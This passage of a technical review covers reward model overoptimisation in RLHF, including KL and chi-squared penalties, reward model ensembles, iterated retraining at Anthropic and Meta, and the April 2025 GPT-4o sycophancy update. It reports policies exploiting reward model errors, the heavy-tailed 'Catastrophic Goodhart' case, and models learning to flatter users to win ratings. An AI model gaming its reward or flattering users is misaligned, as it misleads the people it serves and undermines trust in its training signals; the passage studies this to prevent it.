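"Enough data" can be an enormous amount. If no weight exceeds W, the paper's bound on the excess loss from having finitely many labels is proportional to W and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Doubling W therefore requires four times as many labels for the same guarantee. W can be very large because each pair's weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each token. Suppose a pair contains two 50-token summaries, and each token is 10% more probable under the current policy than under the starting one.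 The pair's weight is then 1.1^100, or about 13,800, and a few such pairs would determine the fit.

The language-model experiments therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001. This reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias that the method was meant to remove. The pair that would have counted 13,800 times now counts 1.01 times.

Retraining the reward model during policy training produced large gains in summarisation. The team labelled pairs of summaries with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and retrained the reward model after every 100,000 sampled outputs. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and two retrainings, the gold model preferred the policy's summaries over the reference ones 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three random seeds. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on one seed. Gains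 on a chatbot task were smaller, at three to four percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model for both the labels and the final judgements, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra retraining lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

The weights are so close to uniform that importance weighting probably does not explain most of the improvement. The method makes two other changes at each retraining: it resets PPO's value network and optimiser, and it moves the reference policy in the KL penalty to the current policy. In a one-seed comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, and the resets alone made almost no difference (60.0%). Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two, so about two thirds of the total gain came without retraining the reward model.

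The ablations also lack a run that retrains with equal weights. A second reward model fitted to the same labels may make different mistakes from the first, so retraining could undo some of the policy's exploits even with equal weights. The clearest evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward network. There, PPO with a frozen reward model improved and then got worse, while retraining with the full, unflattened weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages.

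### What a KL penalty can and cannot stop

The usual defence against overoptimising a frozen reward model is a KL penalty, which works if it is strong enough. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation of a single reward model required a penalty weight of β = 0.2, and the final gold score was considerably lower. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, so its effect was much like that of early stopping.

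A more fundamental problem arises if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the reference model and without becoming any more useful.

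The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that under the reference policy an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion. If the policy produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, its average score rises by about 100 points or more. The KL divergence is

0.01 · log( 0.01 / 10⁻¹² ) + 0.99 · log( 0.99 ) ≈ 0.22 nats

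The policy can gain more reward with even less KL divergence by favoring larger errors. Errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference policy, and producing them 0.1% of the time adds about 1,000 points to the average reward with a KL divergence of 0.03 nats. No fixed β can prevent this, because the gain keeps growing while the divergence shrinks. The formula for the optimal policy uses the average of exp( r_φ / β ) under the reference policy, which is infinite here, so no optimum exists.

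Real reward models give finite scores to texts of limited length, and Kwa and colleagues found that the ones they examined were consistent with light tails. The result is therefore a warning about what the penalty guarantees, and it doesn't explain the overoptimisation in the gold-model experiments.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the chi-squared divergence instead:

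χ² = E_ref[ ( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) − 1 )² ]

The average in χ² is over the reference policy's outputs. χ² squares the probability ratio, whereas KL takes its logarithm, so χ² heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs. In the heavy-tailed example, the square root of χ² is about 10,000 for the first policy and a million for the second, far more than the 100 and 1,000 points they gain.

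This penalty also comes with a guarantee. Rescale r_φ and r* so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let c > 0 be their correlation there. The part of r_φ that is uncorrelated with r* has a standard deviation of √(1 − c²), and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the policy can raise its average by at most that amount times √χ². Hence

E[r*] ≥ ( E[r_φ] − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) ) / c

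When c = 0.8 and a policy has raised the reward model's score by 1, the target reward must have risen by at least 0.5 if χ² = 1. If χ² = 4, the lower bound on the change is −0.25, so the target reward may have fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues report that the chi-squared penalty limited reward hacking better than a KL penalty in four settings, one of them RLHF. However, the guarantee weakens quickly as texts get longer. If the policy's choices at each token were independent, the KL divergence would add up over tokens, but 1 + χ² would multiply. A χ² of 0.05 per token would grow to about 10 after 50 tokens and about 17,000 after 200, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

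### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to detect errors instead of limiting how far the policy moves. Reward models trained on the same labels should agree about familiar outputs but may disagree about unfamiliar ones, because the labels don't determine how the models extrapolate. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in random seed, and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

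Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 1, while answer B gets 5.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. B has the higher mean, 1.4, because of one faulty model. Using the lowest score instead puts A ahead, by 1 to 0.4. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also puts A ahead, since B drops to about −0.2.

In best-of-n sampling, both conservative rules for combining the ensemble's scores avoided overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Taking the mean score still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty to stop it. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, one twentieth of what a single reward model required, and it did not notably reduce performance.

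An ensemble does not protect against an error that all its members share. If all five models learned from the labels to add 0.01 points per word, the lowest of the five scores still rises with length, and the variance stays near zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) reports that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar errors.

### A controller that watches for one-sided progress

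Umer and colleagues replace the single score with three, using a frozen reward model that compares answers along three learned axes. They interpret these as roughly helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The algorithm applies GRPO's normalisation to each axis separately, then adds the results to get the answer's advantage. A policy that improves on one axis but gets worse on the other two may therefore gain nothing.

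A controller adjusts this sum during training. It tracks what share of the total variance in scores comes from each axis, and uses a KL divergence to measure how far the current shares have moved from the initial ones. The paper calls this quantity drift, but it reflects changes in the policy rather than reward model drift, since the reward model's parameters stay fixed.

When drift exceeds 0.2, the controller lowers the weights of axes whose share has grown, raises the other weights and multiplies β by 1.5. For example, if three axes start with equal shares and one grows to 80% while the others fall to 10% each, drift is 0.46. One adjustment then changes the three weights from 1 to about 0.45, 1.27 and 1.27, and raises β from 0.01 to 0.015. Once drift falls below the threshold, the weights and β gradually return to their starting values.

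The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five epochs with and without the controller, using reward models of two sizes. The figures are win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general prompts. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the answers, and the benchmark corrects for the judge's preference for long ones.

| Reward model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
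|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

Without the controller, both runs peaked at the second epoch and then declined, so splitting the reward into three axes did not prevent overoptimisation alone. The controlled runs stayed within a point of their best result. The controller's advantage over early stopping is much smaller than its advantage at epoch 5. Stopping the uncontrolled run with the larger reward model after two epochs would have given 55.92%, less than a point below the controlled run's peak. For the smaller reward model, the peaks differ by about 2.5 points.

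The source of the controller's gains is also unclear. At the end of epoch 3, drift in the uncontrolled runs was 0.18 with the smaller reward model and 0.11 with the larger one. Both values are below the 0.2 threshold that activates the controller, yet the controller had already improved the win rate by almost four points. Drift may have crossed the threshold earlier in the run, but the paper does not discuss the discrepancy. Its ablations also do not separate the change in axis weights from the increase in β, so a stronger KL penalty might account for part of the benefit.

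The method depends on a good initial balance between the axes. With a threshold of 0.05, the controller pulled the policy back so soon that after three epochs the policy did slightly worse than one trained without the controller (52.44% against 52.84%). If the reward model is wrong on all three axes at once, the shares can stay the same while the errors grow.

### A judge that stayed accurate for 100 steps

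A frozen reward model does not always lose accuracy during a run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve maths problems, with a frozen judge providing the reward. The judge estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct, without access to the reference answer. Before training, they calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models, so that about 80% of the solutions it scored at 0.8 would be correct.

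The researchers also checked every solution against the reference answers, so they could track the judge's error throughout training. Over 100 steps and 25,600 solutions, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The judge's expected calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and actual accuracy, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model but read its probabilities from the ordinary next-token output. The policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained on the reference answers. Random rewards raised it only to 72.8%.

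The setting was favourable in several ways. The judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, and the researchers' own company built it. It assessed mathematical correctness, which is a matter of fact, whereas most reward models predict people's preferences. The experiment used one policy and one random seed, and its 100 steps may have been too few for the policy to discover the judge's weaknesses.

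The calibration did not carry over to harder problems, even with the same judge and policy. In a separate 50-step run on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave solutions an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones fairly well, and the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout, so the policy does not seem to have exploited it. The researchers attribute the overconfidence to the calibration data, which came from problems of mixed difficulty, and suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

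## Retraining the reward model in rounds

Iterated RLHF repeatedly retrains the reward model on new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs. Each round corrects errors that the previous policy exposed, but the retrained reward model has other errors that the next policy can exploit. Repeated retraining might therefore remove overoptimisation or only delay it.

### One round as an algorithm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the procedure as a loop. It starts from a supervised model, π_0, which has learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. Round k has seven steps:

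1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the latest policy, π_(k−1).
2. Ask the judges which answer is better, and store the comparisons as dataset D_k.
3. Build a training set from the datasets D_1 to D_k.
4. Fit a new reward model, r_k, to that training set, starting from the same pretrained network every time.
5. Build this round's reward function from the reward models r_1 to r_k.
6. Choose the parameters from which the policy will start.
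7. Train the policy on the reward function to get π_k.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 each involve a choice. The training set can contain only the newest labels, all the labels so far, or a fixed-size sample from every round. The reward function can be the newest reward model, a combination of all the models' scores, or a single model made by averaging their parameters. The policy can continue from where it stopped, restart from the supervised model, or start somewhere in between.

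### Early use at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic retrained the reward model for an early assistant in rounds, about once a week. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) first measured how a frozen reward model fails. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. The researchers attributed this gap to a shortage of labelled answers good enough to score that high.

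A trained policy produces such answers, so crowdworkers compared its outputs. The team added these comparisons to the existing data, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, the team collected comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's comparisons all came from the original models. The other's came in equal thirds from the original models, best-of-n sampling, and policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The amount of data cannot explain this result, but the test does not separate the effect of the trained policies from that of best-of-n sampling.

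The newer comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with the labels on 74% of pairs from the original models, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% of pairs from the trained policies. A reward model's accuracy can therefore fall from one round to the next simply because the answers have become better and harder to tell apart.

Meta also collected labels weekly for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), and eventually gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons. The report says reward model accuracy can quickly degrade without data from the latest chat model, so the team gathered new preferences before each tuning round. The team trained five successive versions, each starting again from the base model. It also standardised the reward scores before subtracting the KL penalty, which helps keep β comparable between reward models that use different scales.

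The Llama 2 team found that the policy needs old data too. Up to the fourth version, the team trained the policy by sampling several answers per prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest score. The third version was trained only on answers sampled from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhymes. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best answers from all previous rounds fixed the problem, but it gives no figures for the improvement.

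### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Companies usually change several things between versions, so their reports cannot show which choice affected the results. Wolf and colleagues varied the choices separately. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Like Coste and colleagues, they replaced the human judges with a gold model, which had 7 billion parameters. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per configuration, except for one configuration that had four seeds.

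The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so it did little to keep the policy close to the reference model. Llama 2 used 0.005 or 0.01, though its rewards may have been on a different scale.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the supervised model, and became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score even at large divergences. When all labels were kept, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed each round, though a small gap remained after four. For most configurations, the gains had flattened after about three rounds.

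### Why old labels are worth keeping

Training each reward model on all the labels so far gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, that meant about 4,000 comparisons, compared with 1,000 when using either a sample from every round or only the newest labels. The sample did only slightly better than the newest labels, so most of the advantage of keeping everything seems to come from having more labels. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger datasets reduce overoptimisation.

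Old labels should also help for another reason when the policy restarts. In the earlier length example, labels on long summaries alone can teach a reward model that shorter is always better. If the policy then restarts at 30 to 50 words, this reward model pushes it towards 10 words, even though readers prefer about 60. Adding the first round's labels on short summaries lets the reward model learn that the best length lies in between, provided it is flexible enough to fit a reward that rises and then falls with length.

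*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) supports mixing old and new data. Its method alternates two policy updates with one reward model update. The policy did better when the reward model was trained on both first-round preferences and comparisons between the updated policy and the previous one than when it was trained on either alone.

### Why combining reward models added little

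With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither averaging the scores of the models from all rounds nor averaging their parameters did clearly better than using the newest model alone. This may be because the older models had not been trained on the kind of answers that the current policy produces, whereas the models in each ensemble that Coste and colleagues tested were all trained on the same labels.

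Averaging the reward models' scores dilutes what the newest model has learned. Suppose the first model scores a 120-word summary 0.8 points above a 40-word one, while the second correctly scores it 1.4 points below. The average puts the longer summary only 0.3 points below. Taking the lowest score can preserve the full correction, but a good answer that any one model underrates stays underrated. The lowest score also depends on each model's zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not determine.

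When the reward models had 160 million parameters, using their average or lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both methods came close to the result of keeping all the labels. Larger reward models may extrapolate better to unfamiliar answers, which would make the older models more useful. Running every past model slows policy training and uses more memory, and both effects grow with each round.

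### Why an overoptimised policy is hard to repair

Restarting the policy from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. Wolf and colleagues compared it with continuing from the last policy, using labels sampled from every round in both cases. Restarted policies improved each round, while continued policies overoptimised again in the second round and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

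The researchers attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which can weaken the policy gradient. With two possible answers, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the log-odds is p · (1 − p) times the difference in reward, where p is the probability of one of them. If the policy has learned to give a bad answer 99.9% of the time, the gradient is about 250 times smaller than at 50%. Sampling 16 answers would produce the better one at least once only 1.6% of the time, so correcting the reward model would not help much.

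Restarting the policy each round keeps it from inheriting the last policy's mistakes, while the bad answers stay in the preference data and improve the reward model. But each restart also discards real improvements, and the policy can move only as far from its starting point as one round of training takes it.

The team also tried a compromise, called linear interpolation towards initialisation:

start of round k = (1 − η) · start of round k−1 + η · end of round k−1

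The formula averages the policies' parameters. With η = 1 the policy continues from the previous round, and with η = 0.5 it starts halfway back to the initial policy. Average gold scores improved steadily under this scheme, and the larger reward model produced bigger gains. Over four rounds, however, the scores stayed below those from full restarts, and runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

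Continuing from the last policy can still work. In the summarisation experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, the policy continued from its current parameters at each retraining and still improved. Their stages were probably short enough for the reward model to be replaced before the policy overoptimised it much, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty, which left ample time for overoptimisation. A team that wants to continue from its last policy therefore has good reason to stop each round early.

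### Comparing reward models by their scores

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most for optimisation. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores that each reward model and the gold model gave to the same answers. They first standardised both sets of scores to mean 0 and variance 1, so that two models that differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor count as identical. They then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

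MMD² = E[ k(a, a′) ] + E[ k(b, b′) ] − 2 · E[ k(a, b) ]

Here a and a′ are scores from the reward model, b and b′ are scores from the gold model, and k measures how similar two scores are. It is 1 when they are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are the same, scores are as similar across the models as within each model, and the MMD is zero.

In each of the four rounds, the MMD first fell as the policy's answers became more like those in the reward model's training data, then rose as the policy moved away from that data. This happened fastest in the first round, so retraining made the reward model reliable over a wider but still limited range.

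The measure has a serious weakness because it doesn't account for which answer received which score. If the gold model gives A +1 and B −1 while the reward model gives A −1 and B +1, the two distributions are identical, even though the reward model ranks the answers backwards. The measure can also change because of harmless differences, such as a different constant added to the scores for each prompt. Standardising the scores removes changes of scale, which matter to a policy trained with a fixed β. In the fourth round, reward models trained only on the newest labels had a consistently low MMD, yet their policies had lower gold scores than policies whose reward models were trained on all the labels. The MMD is therefore useful for spotting where a reward model starts to fail, but a poor basis for choosing between two reward models.

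### What four small rounds leave uncertain

The gold model always applied the same standard, but human judges disagree with one another and may change what they want. If old labels conflict with new ones for that reason, keeping all of them could do harm, and a team might need to give older labels less weight. Each round also had only 1,000 comparisons, while Llama 2 used 1.4 million. With that much data, the difference between keeping all labels and keeping a sample could be much smaller.

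Model size is another reason for caution, because going from 70 million to 160 million parameters changed how well ensembles worked. The flattening after three rounds may partly reflect what such small reward models can learn. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025), a paper on image generation, offers some support for a more general pattern. It retrained its reward model on the latest generator's images each round and found that improvements became marginal after several rounds. Four rounds are also too few to tell whether the remaining overoptimisation would eventually disappear. Wolf and colleagues note that the usual conditions for repeated retraining to converge probably fail here, since a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy.

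### Retraining in a product with millions of users

Developers' practices vary widely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that production systems rarely run RLHF in a single pass, and that developers keep updating the preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models. But *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a public 8-billion-parameter reward model unchanged and adds a length penalty. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) avoids training a reward model, to keep its noise from dominating the gradient, and uses only prompts with answers that a program can check.

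*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. For each version, the team added new comparisons to all the earlier ones and trained a new 70-billion-parameter reward model. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests on randomly chosen users.

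The report includes a rare comparison of successive reward models. The figures below show the percentage of answer pairs from live conversations on which each model agreed with annotators. All dates are in 2024.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 60.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| 18 October | 63.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
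| 18 November | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| 29 December | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

Each reward model predicted the next month's comparisons only slightly better than chance, but accuracy rose to 63–67% once the training data included them. Accuracy on older batches did not fall, which Nie and colleagues attribute to consistent annotation guidelines. On pairs from existing conversations, where annotators judged only the final answers, the models were more accurate on new batches, at about 56–62%.

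Distribution shift from the changing policy may not explain all of this. If it did, the September model should have become steadily worse as the policy kept changing, but it was no worse in December than in October. The batches probably also differed in other ways, such as their prompts or annotators. Disagreement among annotators lowers the figures too. In a separate test, trained reward models agreed with a single randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, but with unanimous groups of three about 71%.

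Frequent retraining did not prevent overoptimisation. The reward model for user traffic scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual win rate of 50–65%, while the win rate for internal traffic fell to 43.7%. In the test on real users, regularity of use barely changed (+0.05%) and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and tries to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally near 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and engagement rose again, but the threshold is only a rule of thumb because it is based on one failure.

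Two of the team's experiments concern the prompts rather than the reward model. Training on prompts from the latest version's traffic, instead of from older versions, increased use by 10.6%. In the other experiment, they removed emojis from answers before scoring them, so that emojis could not raise the score. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer in 120 steps. Retraining the reward model would not have fixed this, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

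The team also decided not to use predicted thumbs-up reactions from users as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying goodnight, so a model trained to predict those reactions learned to favour flattery. OpenAI had seen a similar problem in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its models train on several reward signals, and that the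 choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the trained model behaves.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to better incorporate memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

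A new mix can have this effect even if every component stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the ratings reward scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. Switching from the primary reward alone to a mix weighted 0.6 for the primary reward and 0.4 for ratings makes the flattering answer score 0.02 points higher overall (0.20 − 0.18). At β = 0.1, this switch makes the optimal policy's odds of flattering the user about 25 times higher.

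In this episode, OpenAI deliberately changed the combination of rewards between two versions, and its account does not suggest that the primary reward model had deteriorated. The episode is therefore not an example of gradual reward model drift, or of a frozen reward model losing accuracy as the policy moves. The account includes no weights or measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

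OpenAI's checks missed the problem for different reasons. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the metrics for such tests, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up would do well on those ratings, so the test probably shared a bias with the new reward. Meta's test of version 12 was more informative because it measured behaviour that the reward model only estimated, though engagement can also favour flattery.

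Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

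## How the policy shapes the reward model that will judge it

In iterated RLHF, people compare the policy's outputs, and those comparisons train the next reward model. An update to the policy therefore changes both the outputs being scored now and the reward model that will score later ones. Ordinary training accounts only for the first effect.

### How errors change the next dataset

Casper and colleagues call this feedback loop "auto-induced distributional shift". Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the outputs that people compare, while features it underrates disappear. The reward model's errors can then build up, and they may become harder to correct with feedback once the policy stops producing varied alternatives.

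Suppose a quarter of the summariser's outputs mention the poster's age, which readers neither like nor dislike, but the reward model scores these summaries 1 point too low. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of mentioning age fall by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, which cuts the share of summaries that mention it from 25% to about one in 66,000. If the team then collects 1,000 new pairs from this policy, there is about a 3% chance that any of the 2,000 summaries mentions age, so the new labels almost certainly contain no evidence of the mistake.

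If the reward model instead scores summaries that mention age 1 point too high, their share rises from 25% to about 99.99%. Labellers now see the feature constantly, but that doesn't help much, because a comparison only shows how two summaries differ. Only about one pair in 3,700 contains one summary that mentions age and one that doesn't.

Real runs usually stop before the optimum and keep more variety than this. Old comparisons also help, because they include summaries with and without the feature. Comparing new outputs with those of a fixed reference policy helps too. Casper and colleagues class the problem as tractable, meaning better methods could solve it within RLHF.

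### The part of the gradient that ordinary training omits

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads, and the reward model follows by refitting to the policy's outputs.

Let L(θ, φ) be the reward model's average loss on outputs from π_θ, and let φ̂(θ) be the parameters that minimise it. If J(θ, φ) is the usual objective, the average score minus the KL penalty, then a policy judged by the refitted reward model has the objective

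F(θ) = J( θ, φ̂(θ) )

Since θ appears twice, the chain rule gives two terms:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ · dφ̂/dθ

The ordinary policy gradient is ∂J/∂θ, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the other term the parameter-steering gradient. Calculating it requires dφ̂/dθ, the change in the refitted parameters as the policy changes. At the minimum ∂L/∂φ = 0, and this must remain true as θ moves, so

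H · dφ̂/dθ + ∂²L/∂φ∂θ = 0

dφ̂/dθ = − H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ, which describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

A small example shows what the extra term does. Suppose a 30-word summary has a target reward of 0, and let a be the number of extra words, in tens. Readers like extra words up to a point, so the target reward is 6a − a². This is 9 at 60 words and back to 0 at 90. The reward model can only give a fixed number of points, w, for every ten extra words, so its score is w · a. The policy writes all its summaries at one length, and people rate them directly. After each small policy update, the team refits the reward model to the current summaries alone. The refit makes the score equal the rating, so w = 6 − a. Without a KL penalty, the two terms are

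ordinary gradient: w = 6 − a

steering gradient: a · dw/da = −a

Their sum, 6 − 2a, is the slope of the target reward, and it is zero at the best length of 60 words. The ordinary gradient is still 3 at that length, so ordinary training makes the summaries longer until they reach 90 words. The reward model scores the current summaries perfectly throughout, but it mispredicts how the reward would change if they became longer. Refitting it on summaries of a single length does not fix that.

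### The steering term as an extra reward

Gauthier and colleagues show that the steering gradient has the same form as a policy gradient, so it can be written as an addition to each answer's reward:

r_eff(x, y) = r_φ(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y)

The influence function I(x, y), a tool from statistics, gives the direction in which φ would move if the reward model's training put slightly more weight on this answer. ḡ is the average gradient of the score with respect to φ over the policy's outputs. Their product measures how much that extra weight would raise the average score of those outputs.

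With squared-error training on the target reward r*, the extra reward is

− ( r_φ(x, y) − r*(x, y) ) · ḡ · H⁻¹ · ∇_φ r_φ(x, y)

The first factor is the reward model's error on the answer. The product of the other factors is usually positive if lowering this answer's score would also lower the scores of typical answers. In that case, overrated answers lose reward and underrated ones gain it. For an unusual answer, the product can be negative, and an overrated answer then gains reward.

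Maximising a future score would make a policy better, and the reason is clearest when people give ratings and the reward model includes a constant that can shift every score. Refitting the reward model with squared error makes its average error on the policy's outputs zero, because otherwise changing the constant would reduce the loss. The average score therefore equals the average rating, and F(θ) is the average rating minus the KL penalty, however crude the reward model is in other respects.

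This argument depends on the ratings being truthful, because the steering term can correct errors the reward model makes in learning from the labels, but not errors in the labels themselves. If hurried labellers add a point for every ten extra words, the ratings become 7a − a², and the full gradient leads to 65 words instead of 60. If confident falsehoods get high ratings, the full gradient favours those too. Gauthier and colleagues themselves describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can make the reward model overestimate it.

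Comparisons complicate this because they do not determine the zero of the reward scale. A team might shift the scores after every refit so that the current policy's outputs average zero. This leaves the ordinary policy gradient unchanged, but it makes the reward part of F zero for every policy, so only the KL penalty remains. Gauthier and colleagues extend their result to comparisons between the policy's outputs and those of a reference policy, with a regularisation term in the reward model's loss. A team using F as its objective would need to keep the zero fixed in this or a similar way.

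### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues expect that when training drops the steering term, the policy will exploit the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting outputs will reinforce those errors. They call this "alignment collapse". In their informal explanation, which differs slightly, retraining may correct the error the policy has just exploited, but by then the policy has moved to outputs where the reward model has other errors. The 90-word summaries follow this second pattern.

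They prove that ordinary training settles on a suboptimal policy in one simplified case. Each answer is a list of numbers, y, and the reward model scores it as a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights w. With a penalty of (β/2) · ‖y‖², the policy's best answer is y = w/β, which points in the same direction as the weights. The reward model's gradient update on that answer can change the length of w but cannot change its direction. The policy therefore stays on the line set by the initial weights, no matter how many labels people provide. Under conditions on the learning rate and the penalty, it also overshoots the best point on that line. This is an extreme version of the missing-feature problem, since the policy never produces the answers that would reveal a better direction.

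A simulation with a small neural network gave a similar result. The policy chose ten numbers, and the target reward was a single narrow peak. The reward model had two layers of 32 units and trained on the 50 most recent samples. Over 4,000 rounds, the ordinary policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while a policy with a correction based on the true reward ended close to it.

Changing the reward model's size or memory made a large difference. When the reward model had two layers of 256 units, ordinary training largely avoided collapse. Increasing the smaller network's memory from 1 sample to 500 did not consistently help, but keeping the entire history brought the ordinary policy close to the peak. With five new samples per round, the full history grew to 20,000 samples, while a memory of 500 covered only the latest 100 rounds.

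Capacity and memory may help only in combination, because old labels on shorter summaries are useful only if the reward model can fit a reward that rises and then falls. The reward model in the length example can't, so if it were fitted to summaries spread evenly from 30 words to the current length, it would keep rewarding extra words until the summaries reached 110 words, which is worse than discarding the old ones.

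### Why retraining can still improve a policy

In four-round experiments by Wolf and colleagues, retraining narrowed the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, which appears to conflict with the prediction of collapse. Their setup differs from the one behind that prediction in three relevant ways.

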